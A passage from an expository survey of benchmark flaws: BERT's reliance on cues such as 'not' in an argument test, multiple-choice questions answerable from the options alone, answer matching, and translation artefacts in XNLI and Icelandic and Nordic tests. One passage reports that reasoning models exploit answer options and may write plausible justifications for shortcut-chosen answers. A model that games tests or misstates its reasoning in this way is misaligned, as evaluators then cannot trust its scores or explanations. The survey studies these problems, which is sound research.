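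Niven and Kao recommend the median as the better measure of BERT's usual performance. They focused on the best run to show that even its score came from shortcuts. They later found a bug in how their code set the seeds. In their reruns, the larger model's median fell to 69.0% and its best run rose to 77.5%, while the smaller model's best run rose from 68.5% to 72.5%.

### Three measures of a cue

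A cue here is a word or pair of words whose presence in a warrant helps predict whether that warrant is right. Niven and Kao define three quantities for a cue *k* in a dataset of *n* items:

- *Applicability*, α, is the number of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains *k*.
- *Productivity*, π, is the share of those α items in which the warrant containing *k* is the right one.
- *Coverage*, ξ, is α / *n*, the share of all items to which the cue applies.

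"Not" occurs in only one of the Google item's warrants, so it applies to that item, and that warrant is the right answer. "Redirect" doesn't apply because it occurs in both warrants.

With two possible answers, a cue helps if its productivity is above 50%. Someone who picks the warrant with the cue whenever it applies, and guesses otherwise, can expect to score

ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2

"Not" was the strongest single-word cue that Niven and Kao found. They report its productivity and coverage, and the other figures follow from those:

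| Set | Items | Applicability | Productivity (%) | Coverage (%) | Score from "not" alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,210 | about 800 | 65 | 66 | 59.9 |
| Development | 316 | about 140 | 62 | 44 | 55.3 |
| Test | 444 | about 340 | 52 | 77 | 51.5 |
| All | 1,970 | about 1,260 | 61 | 64 | 57.0 |

The cue is strong in the training set but nearly useless in the test set, where 52% of 340 items is well within chance of an even split. This agrees with what Habernal and colleagues saw in the competition. All the systems solved the same 32 test items, in which the right warrant contained a negation. The systems had learned to follow "not", and none of them solved another 13 items, in which the negation tended to be in the wrong warrant.

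So "not" can't explain a score of 77%, or even one of 60%. Niven and Kao say it is one of many cues and mention "is", "do", "are", "will not" and "cannot". They also found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, apparently because it had learned when to ignore the word. But they give no figures for the other cues on the test set, and they counted only single words and pairs. The main evidence that BERT used cues comes from a different experiment.

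### Warrants without an argument

Like the hypothesis-only baselines for SNLI, this experiment removed the part of the input that should make the question answerable. Without a reason and a claim, neither warrant is right or wrong. Niven and Kao retrained BERT on the warrants alone, and also with only the reason or only the claim added back:

| What BERT was given | Mean (%) | Median (%) | Best run (%) |
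|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, claim and warrants | 67.1 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Warrants only | 65.6 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 60.0 | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| Claim and warrants | 53.2 | 50.3 | 73.2 |

"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" attributes BERT's entire best score of 77% to shortcuts. BERT reaches 71% when given only the warrants. Adding the reason raises the score by about four points, and adding the claim raises it by two.

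This sum is weak evidence because it adds differences between the luckiest of 20 runs, and there is no reason to expect the two gains to add up. Adding the reason or the claim lowered BERT's median score, probably because more of those runs failed to train.

The comparison of medians is more reliable. BERT's median accuracy is 71.2% with the full input and 67.5% with the warrants alone, so it can get about four fifths of its margin over guessing without seeing any argument. The remaining 3.7 points amount to about 16 test items and could come from other cues or from some actual use of the argument.

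Some of the cues in the warrants may come from opinion rather than style. If commenters tend to assume things that most people believe, the more believable warrant will be right more often, and a model could take the shortcut of picking it without using the argument.

Srikanth and Rudinger later raised another objection, about SNLI, that a model able to answer without the context may still use the context when it has it. Settling this requires items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

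### Negating the claim

Such items are easy to produce because of how the workers wrote the warrants. Each wrong warrant began as an assumption that makes the reason support the opposite claim, so negating the claim makes that warrant the right one. In the negated copy of the Google item, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly. The reason and both warrants keep their wording, but the right answer is now the warrant in which every other search engine redirects to Google.

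In their report on the competition, Habernal and colleagues had suggested doubling the test set this way. Niven and Kao doubled both the development and test sets, keeping the originals alongside the copies.

A rule that looks only at the warrants makes the same choice in both halves of a pair, so it is right exactly once and scores 50%. The productivity of "not", and of any other cue in the warrants, becomes exactly 50% too. The same goes for a rule that uses the reason and the warrants, since the reason doesn't change. A score above 50% requires changing the answer when the claim changes:

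accuracy = 1/2 + (share of pairs with both right − share with both wrong) / 2

BERT's mean score on the doubled test set was 50.4%, its median was 50.5% and its best was 53.3%. Pairs with both answers right therefore outnumbered pairs with both wrong by one percentage point in the median run and by under seven points in the best run. The BERT versions trained without the claim also scored 50%, but the design guarantees that result for them, so it isn't further evidence.

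### Does chance accuracy mean no understanding?

Niven and Kao conclude that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension," which is a fair description of the models they tested. They even chose settings and stopping points on the doubled development set, which would have favored any version of the model that used the claim.

The result is less clear evidence about BERT's ability to learn the task. In this experiment, BERT was trained only on the original claims. The first published version of the paper misdescribed this, and a later version corrected it. No training item paired the same reason and warrants with the opposite claim, so a model could ignore the claim during training with little penalty. With 1,210 examples and strong cues in the warrants, BERT had an easier pattern to learn than the intended one.

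BERT scored above chance when Niven and Kao included negated copies in the training set. They mention this in a footnote, without the score, and attribute it to patterns that hold across claims and warrants together. In the Google pair, for example, the claim and the right warrant both contain "not" in the original, and neither does in the copy. A model could get both right by picking the warrant that matches the claim in having or lacking "not", without any knowledge of search engines. Adding negated copies to the test removes cues in the warrants alone, but not cues that depend on the claim and warrant together.

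However, a model that had begun to follow the arguments would also score above chance after such training, and the footnote gives no way to tell the two explanations apart. Rewording the claims, for example by replacing "is not a harmful monopoly" with "is harmless", would help separate them. In their original paper, Habernal and colleagues had trained simpler, pre-BERT models on opposite claims, and those models did no better than guessing.

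The copies also change the arguments. "People can choose not to use Google" is a natural reason for thinking that Google isn't a harmful monopoly. The copy pairs this reason with the claim that Google *is* one, so the argument works only if the warrant overrides the reason: people can choose not to use Google, *but* all the other search engines lead back to it. Some copies are worse. In one original, the claim is that college students' votes matter, and the reason is that students have the best chance of knowing history. The wrong warrant is that knowing history doesn't mean we will repeat it. In the copy, this warrant has to support the claim that their votes *don't* matter, which it hardly does.

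People might therefore do worse on the copies than on the originals, but Niven and Kao didn't test anyone on the copies. Poor copies can't explain BERT's result, because a model that followed even half of the arguments would score well above 50%. But they make it uncertain what a perfect reader would score.

### Scores from later models

In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran nine models on the original and the negation-balanced test without fine-tuning. They put each warrant into the argument and took the version whose words had the higher average probability under the model as its answer. The larger BERT scored 47.7% on the original test and 51.7% on the balanced one, and the larger RoBERTa scored 54.3% and 59.9%. All nine models did better on the balanced test.

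RoBERTa's 59.9% is too far above 50% to be luck, even if the test had only 444 items. Without any training on the task, it did better on the balanced test than BERT did after fine-tuning on the original items. Matching negations could explain some of this, because text in which the claim and the warrant fit together in that way may be more probable. The paper lists human accuracy as 90.9% on both tests, but that is the trained participants' score on the original questions, apparently carried over to the balanced test.

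Recent models do far better on the original test. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, gave it to several of them as one of 46 argumentation tasks. The scores are macro-averaged F1, which should be close to accuracy on a test with two balanced answers:

| Model | No examples | Four examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 22 billion weights | 65.2 | 77.9 | 75.3 |
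| Qwen3, 32 billion | 85.0 | 87.6 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 86.5 | 90.8 | 54.9 |

With four solved examples in the prompt, Llama scores as well as people with extensive training in argumentation. The low scores for step-by-step reasoning are at least partly due to the scoring. Llama sometimes did not follow the required answer format, Qwen3 often reached its length limit before answering, and Ajjour and colleagues replaced missing answers with random ones.

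The cues that BERT learned are unlikely to explain Llama's results. In its best run, BERT reached 71% from the warrants alone after training on 1,210 examples, while Llama scored 86.5 with no examples. Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the dataset has been freely available online since 2018 and may have been in the newer models' training text.

ArgBench doesn't include the negated copies, and there seem to be no published scores for recent models on them. Niven and Kao's files are also public, so a model could have memorised both the original and negated versions of an item. A convincing test would need newly worded claims, but one careful writer could produce them for all 444 items in a few days.

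## Multiple-choice questions answered without the question

BERT scored 71% on the argument test when it saw only the warrants, which are the two answer options. The same experiment can be run on any multiple-choice benchmark. In a choices-only test, a model has to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. This is a partial-input baseline, like the hypothesis-only baseline for SNLI.

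In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger gave four language models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points.

The clues can be as simple as an option's length or format. One biology question in MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of university subjects, is about which parts of a eukaryotic cell bacteria lack. Nine of the options list three parts each, and the right one lists six. In a chemistry question about the total change in entropy when a gas expands, nine options end in "J/K" and the right one is "0" with no unit. Google's Gemma 3, given the full question, calculated the change for the gas alone, got 2.88, and wrongly chose the nearest option, 3.2.

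Avoiding such clues takes expert work. A wrong option has to tempt someone with a shaky grasp of the subject, and it has to resemble the right answer in length, grammar and detail. The writer needs to know what mistakes people make, and somebody has to check that the option is actually wrong. A test with 1,000 questions and ten options each needs 9,000 wrong options. Many benchmark makers now have a language model write them.

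### Measuring what the options give away

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They tested it on items it hadn't seen and called its score shortcut accuracy. If a benchmark had no training set, they trained on a random half of the test set and tested on the other half.

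These accuracies are hard to compare directly, because guessing scores 50% with two options and 10% with ten. Suppose the model can work out the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses among *m* options on the rest. Then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*, so *k* = (accuracy − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

| Benchmark | Source of the wrong options | Chance (%) | Shortcut accuracy (%) | *k* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
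| MMLU | Human examinations | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU's, plus more by GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | Experts with a model's help | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU, remade with YourBench | A language model | 25, if four options | 61 | 48 |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | The benchmark's authors | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | A language model | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | HellaSwag's, filtered | 25 | 93 | 91 |

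SuperGPQA expands GPQA, a graduate-level science test whose designers took explicit steps to prevent choices-only shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues report choices-only accuracy on SuperGPQA as a rise from 10% to 34%. The 10% is the chance level for ten options, not GPQA's score, so the rise shows that SuperGPQA's options contain clues but doesn't show that GPQA's contain fewer.

They give no chance level for the 61% on the YourBench version of MMLU, in which a model wrote the questions as well as the options. If each question had four options, as in MMLU, *k* would be 48%, and with ten it would be 57%. Both values are far above the 19% for the original MMLU.

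The paper describes shortcut accuracy as a lower bound on the share of items that a model can solve without the question. That can't be right as stated, because a model would get about 25% right by guessing on a four-option test with no clues. Correcting for guessing gives a better estimate for MMLU, 19% rather than 39%.

The classifier may score 41% on MMLU-Pro because it has learned to recognize GPT-4 Turbo's style and can discard the options GPT-4 Turbo wrote. If each item has its four original options and six from GPT-4 Turbo, a classifier that discarded those six and did as well on the remaining four as on MMLU would score 39%. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would mean that the six extra options made the test almost no harder for a model that relied on shortcuts.

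Fine-tuning shows that the clues exist, but not that models normally use them. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options. This distinction also matters when fixing a benchmark. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag that was filtered after models scored up to 70% by prompting alone. Prompted models do score lower on GoldenSwag, but a model trained on the options scores higher on it than on HellaSwag. The filter removed clues that models use without training but left many that they can learn.

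### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model under test gets only the question, without the options, and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether this answer means the same thing as the reference answer, which is the right option from the original test. The second model doesn't need to know how to solve the problem, whereas the judges described earlier often have to decide for themselves whether an answer is correct.

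To compare grading methods, they used Scott's π, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If both graders accept 70% of answers and they agree on 85%, then *P*ₑ is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and π is 0.27/0.42, or 0.64.

They started with hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark on which a program can check free-form answers reliably. For answers by a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, agreement with that program was as follows:

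| Grading method | π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, by which option the model finds most probable | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, matching | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, matching | 0.98 |

Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, even though the two methods often disagreed about individual problems. The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice because the matchers graded the same answers as the program, while each multiple-choice format required a new attempt. A model doesn't always solve the same problems on every attempt.

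For questions with answers in words, two of the researchers graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro and 792 to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 GPQA questions. The best of the matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. However, the humans also graded by comparing each response with the reference answer, because few people could check such questions unaided. The result therefore shows that models can do this comparison as well as people, but if the reference answer is wrong, both will make the same mistake.

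Removing the options lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by over 20%, and the best model got 60%. Removing them also changed the ranking of models. Running the test without options cost no more than running it as multiple choice, because models write longer answers when they have options to consider.

Many questions can't be used once the options are removed. "Which of the following is correct?" has no answer without them, and other questions have several good answers. After filtering, 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond remained, with fewer from law, psychology and history. The converted test is more valid, but having fewer questions makes it less precise. With 126 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of 8.6 points either way.

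Answer matching also depends on the grading model, and it has worked well only with recent models. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a system could raise its score by giving vague or multiple answers. Their instructions to the matching model may encourage this, since they allow a response to contain "additional possible correct answers" as long as it covers the reference. In a language with few annotators, someone would also have to check the matching model's grading in that language.

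### Working out the missing question

A person who sees only the options "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum" might guess that the question is about renewable resources and choose "trees". This takes some knowledge of the subject. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that models often do the same, and that answering correctly from the options alone is therefore not always a sign of bad data.

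In one study, 12 models answered 1,000 questions from each of MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without writing out its reasoning first. All 12 beat chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy on the full questions in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but on the options alone in only 15. Longer reasoning barely improved GPT-5 Mini's accuracy without the question.

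On SuperGPQA, a few models that answered without reasoning, including GPT-5 Mini, did almost as well without the question as with it. Their scores on the full test may therefore come largely from the options. Reasoning widened the gap between scores with and without the question, which suggests that it helped the models use the question.

To see how models succeed without the question, the researchers read and coded 180 correct and incorrect reasoning traces on ARC from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model. They found five strategies:

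- recalling relevant facts
- eliminating options that are false or make no sense
- describing patterns among the options, such as three being non-renewable resources
- guessing the missing question and answering it
- using a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

Shallow cues were less common than the other strategies. Using one roughly halved the odds of a right answer on ARC and made no significant difference on MMLU. When a model guessed the question and got the answer right, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it got the answer wrong, its guess matched 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU.

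That contrast could arise because guessing the question leads to the answer, or because picking the answer leads to the question. Someone who picked "trees" for no good reason and then made up a question to fit would probably come up with the one about renewable resources, while someone who picked "aluminum" would make up a different question, which would be wrong.

The traces did pass some checks. GPT-5 could identify from a trace which option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time, and when the researchers planted oddities such as duplicate options, the models either mentioned them or changed their answers. These results make the traces more credible, but a model could still choose an answer based on a shallow cue and write a plausible justification for it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger therefore treat the traces as "soft evidence".

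Their argument is strongest against the claim that models must be cheating if they can answer without the question. It is a weaker defense of multiple choice as a measure of what a model can produce unaided, which is Chandak and colleagues' main concern, because inferring a question from its options is a real skill but users rarely supply four candidate answers. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options, and found that reasoning models were especially good at exploiting the options. That finding is compatible with the small benefit of reasoning in choices-only tests, because a model that has both the question and the options can also work backward from the answers, as Gemma did with the entropy problem.

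### Auditing twelve benchmarks

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a tool that uses language models to find flawed questions. The tool counts a shortcut only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) pick the right answer without the question and the question they infer differs from the real one. It also checks whether an item appears online and whether it breaks any of 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions, such as having exactly one best answer, plausible wrong options, and options of similar length.

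They ran it on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Source of the items | Solved from options alone (%) | Shortcut (%) | Two or more writing errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Student exams | 55 | 6 | 43 |
| MMLU | Student exams | 49 | 9 | 64 |
| SAT mathematics | Student exams | 38 | 21 | 25 |
| SuperGPQA | Experts and a model | 27 | 10 | 77 |
| SocialIQA | Crowd workers | 52 | 23 | 95 |
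| HellaSwag | A language model | 84 | 14 | 100 |
| TruthfulQA | The benchmark's authors | 83 | 6 | 97 |
| Average of all 12 | | 48 | 13 | 77 |

On TruthfulQA, the stricter definition reduces the share of apparently affected items from 83% to 6%. It can still count a lucky guess as a shortcut when the model infers the wrong question, and it can miss a real shortcut when the model picks the odd one out and then invents a question that fits. The tool's judgments are also imperfect. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on shortcuts 82% of the time (kappa 0.61), and agreement was lower for writing errors (kappa 0.53) and online copies (kappa 0.44).

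In education, a multiple-choice question that breaks two question-writing rules is unacceptable, but some of these rules matter less for a benchmark. For example, one requires numerical options to be in ascending order, and another forbids unfinished sentences, which some benchmarks use by design.

Ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 83% on the rest. Some of that gap reflects which benchmarks the clean items come from, but it also appears within SuperGPQA, where the averages were 45% and 57%. Even there, the flawed questions may be about harder subjects. Shortcuts had little effect under the strict definition, with models averaging 77% on items with and without them. If every item that models solved from the options counts as flawed, models averaged 85% on those items and 69% on the others. But easy items are easy with or without the question, so this doesn't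 show that the options caused the difference.

Removing items with shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first, GPT-5 from first to second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth. Random subsets of the same size changed the ranking less. But only about 1,600 items remained, and Gemini led GPT-5 by 96.1% to 95.8%, a net lead of about five answers, which can't be significant under McNemar's test.

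### Repairing an item

Adding more wrong options can make a benchmark harder because some of the added options are also defensible answers. The BenchMarker audit found that 17% of MMLU-Pro's items broke the rule that wrong options should be plausible, compared with 7% in MMLU, and 22% had more than one defensible answer, compared with 10%. One question is about how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The right answer is "zero", but a model added "does not change" as a wrong option. The two mean the same thing, so a system that understands the physics has to guess which one is marked correct.

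Language models can't yet reliably repair flawed questions either. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, a Claude Sonnet model and a Qwen model the errors they had found in TruthfulQA items and asked for corrected versions. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items contained a new error.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger repaired one ARC item by hand. The question is which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, meaning one that releases heat:

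| | Original options | Repaired options |
|---|---|---|
| A (right answer) | car engine | gas stove |
| B | refrigerator | refrigerator |
| C | frying pan | frying pan |
| D | glass bottle | glass bottle |

Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three options belong in a kitchen. The repaired item replaces the engine with a gas stove, which also burns fuel and releases heat. It tests the same knowledge, but all four options now belong in a kitchen. Gemini then picked the glass bottle as the odd one out, which was wrong.

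The repair kept the odd-one-out cue but made it point to a wrong answer. That works for a single item. If a benchmark's writers did it every time, a model fine-tuned on the options could learn to rule out the odd one. It could then guess among the other three and be right one time in three instead of one in four, without reading the question.

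## Translated tests in languages with few annotators

Repairing a test question, as with the car engine and the gas stove, takes someone who knows the subject and reads the language well. In most languages such people are hard to find, so researchers usually test models on translations of English benchmarks. Many languages don't have even that. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, gives these coverage figures:

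| Region | Languages | Covered | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,144 | 64 | AfroBench |
| Southeast Asia | about 1,300 | 36 | SEACrowd |
| South Asia | about 800 | 29 | IndicGenBench |
| Americas (indigenous languages) | over 1,000 | fewer than 25 | several benchmarks combined |

The share is below 4% in every region. At least 150 African languages have some form of speech recognition, which is more than the number that appear in a major benchmark.

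Marivate argues that the bottleneck is a shortage of skilled people. Developers can add a language to a model much faster than anyone can find speakers able to check the results. Marivate calls this gap the annotation scarcity paradox, and it has grown as models have moved from labelling text to writing it. Judging whether a generated answer is accurate, fluent and culturally appropriate takes much deeper knowledge of the language than ordinary literacy. The few people who have that knowledge often work for little or no pay, and their communities rarely have a say in what happens to the data. Using language models as judges doesn't remove the shortage, because somebody still has to check the judge in each language.

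When annotators are scarce, they can check only the test items estimated to best separate strong models from weak ones. But making that estimate requires a set of annotated items, which the worst-served languages lack. Marivate's evidence for a shortage of annotators is a selection of published cases, mostly from Africa. It does not include a count of available annotators, so it supports the claim of a shortage but gives little indication of its size.

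Translating an English test partly solves the shortage of annotators. The translated test keeps the English labels, so translators don't need to be able to answer the questions, and every language gets the same items. Both advantages depend on the translation leaving the task unchanged.

### XNLI and the missing shared words

XNLI is a natural language inference test in 15 languages, with 2,490 development pairs and 5,010 test pairs in each. Annotators labelled the pairs in English, and professionals then translated them into the other 14 languages. They translated each premise separately from its hypothesis, and *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) showed that this changes the test.

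Suppose one translator gets the premise below and another gets the hypothesis:

| | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| English | The doctor parked the car outside the hospital. | The doctor parked the car. |
| Spanish | El médico aparcó el coche delante del hospital. | El doctor estacionó el auto. |

Both Spanish sentences are correct, and the premise still entails the hypothesis. But every word of the English hypothesis appears in its premise, while the Spanish sentences share only "el". The HANS test showed that models trained on MultiNLI tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, so the Spanish translation removes a clue these models use in English.

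The models' answers fit this explanation. Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a relative of RoBERTa pretrained on 100 languages, on MultiNLI's English examples and tested it on XNLI, where each label is correct for a third of the pairs. The model chose "entailment" for 32.4% of the English development pairs but only 27.0% of those in other languages, where it chose "neutral" for 37.8%.

If translation is the cause, training on translated text should help even when the text is in a language that isn't tested. Artetxe and colleagues therefore machine-translated the training set into Finnish, which isn't one of XNLI's languages, again translating premises and hypotheses separately. Average development accuracy over the 15 XNLI languages rose from 81.0% to 83.4%, although the model was trained on no more examples than before. English accuracy fell from 90.4% to 90.2%.

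They also tried the opposite approach, machine-translating the test into English and having an English-only model answer it. They trained this model, RoBERTa, on English sentences that had been machine-translated into Finnish and back, again to match the kind of text in the test. Accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.3%.

On the final test set, the multilingual approach beat the best earlier result of its kind by 2.8 points, and the English approach did so by 4.3. The training data alone accounts for 2.3 and 3.7 of those points, respectively. The rest came from using the development set to correct each model's tendency to choose some labels too often. For the multilingual model, the average gap between English and the other 14 languages shrank from 9.4 points to 6.2, so about a third of the original gap was due to translated text rather than to the languages themselves.

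In a control experiment, training on translated data gave an advantage only when the test was also a translation, so it probably doesn't make models better at inference in general. All the non-English inference tests that Artetxe and colleagues knew of were translations, so they had native speakers write 2,490 new pairs in Spanish. On these, XLM-R scored 81.0% after ordinary training and between 80.8% and 81.4% after the four kinds of translated training, which is no clear improvement. When professionals translated the same pairs into English, the model scored 77.5% after ordinary training and between 78.3% and 78.8% after translated training.

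Training on translated data also made RoBERTa worse at some of the inferences XNLI is meant to measure. Its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on pairs that depend on opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", though it rose from 64.9% to 80.6% on English pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. The gain on XNLI came from a closer match between the training and test data.

Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could instead lie in the English data, because the overlap between entailed sentences is itself an artefact, which translation happens to reduce. Either way, the English and translated versions differ in difficulty for a model that uses this overlap as a clue. The researchers recommend writing items separately in each language or, failing that, translating whole documents so that related sentences stay consistent. They found a weaker effect on two question-answering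 tests whose translators had seen the question and the relevant passage together.

The choice of translator still affects XNLI scores. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, gave 25 recent models the same items in English, in the benchmark's human translation, and in a new translation by a language model. They did the same with Belebele, a reading test:

| Test | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
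|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 91.2 | 81.2 | 87.1 |
| Belebele | 98.8 | 94.1 | 97.7 |

The models scored higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, though only 12 of the differences were significant. On XNLI in Vietnamese, they scored 14.4 points lower than in English with the human translation and 5.0 points lower with the language model's. Du and colleagues suggest that language models stay close to the English wording, which makes the text easier for other models, and conclude that such translations understate the real gap. That is plausible, but XNLI's human translations probably overstate the gap, for the reasons Artetxe and colleagues found. Without Vietnamese items written by Vietnamese speakers, it's unclear which figure is closer to the real gap.

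### An audit of twelve Icelandic benchmarks

XNLI at least had professional translators. Many newer benchmarks in smaller languages are unchecked machine translations. Two public leaderboards rank models on Icelandic, one run by the Icelandic company Miðeind and the other by a European project called EuroEval. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined twelve of the benchmarks behind them. Three of the researchers, all trained in both Icelandic linguistics and language processing, read a random tenth of each benchmark, up to 250 items. They gave each item one of three labels:

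- valid
- flawed, for errors in spelling, grammar or vocabulary
- severely flawed, for wrong answers, other serious faults, or text that was clearly or poorly machine-translated

| Benchmark | How its makers produced it | Items read | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | Human translation, adapted to Iceland | 109 | 0.54 | None severely flawed |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | Machine translation | 112 | 0.61 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
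| MultiWikiQA | Questions written by a language model | 250 | 0.71 | Under half valid |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | Machine translation | 112 | 0.39 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | 0.31 | Under 10% valid |
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | 0.22 | None valid |

Agreement here is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but counts a disagreement between "valid" and "severely flawed" as worse than one between neighbouring labels. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 across the twelve benchmarks. HellaSwag had the lowest value, but its three annotators rejected every item and disagreed only about how bad each one was. Since none of the 250 items was valid by these annotators' standards, the upper limit of the Wilson interval for the share of valid items in the whole benchmark is 1.5%.

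HellaSwag asks for the best ending to a passage, so its options are often sentence fragments, which are hard to translate on their own. The problem also occurs in languages other than Icelandic. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) reports an automatic quality check of benchmarks machine-translated into 20 other European languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, HellaSwag's median score was between 0.42 and 0.65, depending on the language, while ARC's was 0.97 or 0.98. For about 3% of HellaSwag's English items, at least one translation was missing all the text of an answer option.

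The two Icelandic versions of ARC both came from the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between 20% and 55% valid is therefore more likely to reflect the instructions and the cleaning than the model's command of Icelandic. Miðeind's version gives the people in the questions Icelandic names, which usually works but turned Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about his method of treating milk. In EuroEval's version, one question consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. (EuroEval's software has a filter for very repetitive items, but the published data still includes this one.)

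Surprisingly, a rather low share of Belebele's Icelandic items were valid, although its creators had reported that fluent experts did all the translating without machine translation. In one item, every option is a place and the right answer is the country Turkey, but the Icelandic text has *kalkúnn*, the bird. No fluent speaker would choose that word, and Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used a machine translation service for at least some of the work. Some of the benchmarks that other studies, including Du and colleagues' comparison, count as human translations may have the same problem.

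Tests built from text by native speakers can also be flawed. ScaLA, a grammar test, takes real Icelandic sentences, deletes a word or swaps two neighbouring ones, and labels the result ungrammatical. In one item, the sentence is still grammatical after the word for "bill" is deleted. The designers had checked only a sample of Danish to confirm that these changes made sentences ungrammatical. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in IndicIFEval, a benchmark from India whose natively written part had substantially more flagged items than its translated part.

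The Icelandic audit has limits, most of which the team acknowledges. The annotators knew which benchmarks were machine translations, and the definition of "severely flawed" included text that was clearly machine-translated, so some items may have failed because they sounded foreign, even if they were answerable. Some samples were small, especially MMLU's 28 items, and annotators may have drawn the line between "flawed" and "severely flawed" in different places. The team left out two datasets that some members had helped create. The main limit is that the team didn't test any models on the items. A model may well understand a clumsy question and answer it correctly, so the audit doesn't show how much the flaws change scores or rankings.

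### Native and translated tests side by side

A direct way to find out is to give the same models a translated test and a test written in the language, then compare the results. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, did this in October 2026 with 29 models and five Nordic and Baltic languages. They paired seven native tests with machine-translated questions from MMLU, the test of school and university subjects:

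| Native test | Language | Items | Rank agreement | Extra variation explained (points) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University entrance and professional licensing exams | Swedish | 545 | 0.89 | 12.8 | Robust |
| State school exams | Estonian | 1,614 | 0.88 | 2.4 | Robust |
| INCLUDE, a collection of local exams | Lithuanian | 534 | 0.87 | 7.6 | Robust |
| Quiz by the public broadcaster | Norwegian | 3,600 | 0.85 | 4.1 | Robust |
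| Citizenship and residence exams | Danish | 668 | 0.82 | 0.9 | Marginal |
| INCLUDE | Estonian | 224 | 0.72 | 5.9 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts, on Swedish people and events | Swedish | 1,292 | 0.51 | 3.5 | None |

Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which compares the models two at a time. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The 29 models form 406 pairs, so a τ of 0.89 means that the tests rank about 22 pairs in opposite orders, and a τ of 0.51 means that they do so for about 100.

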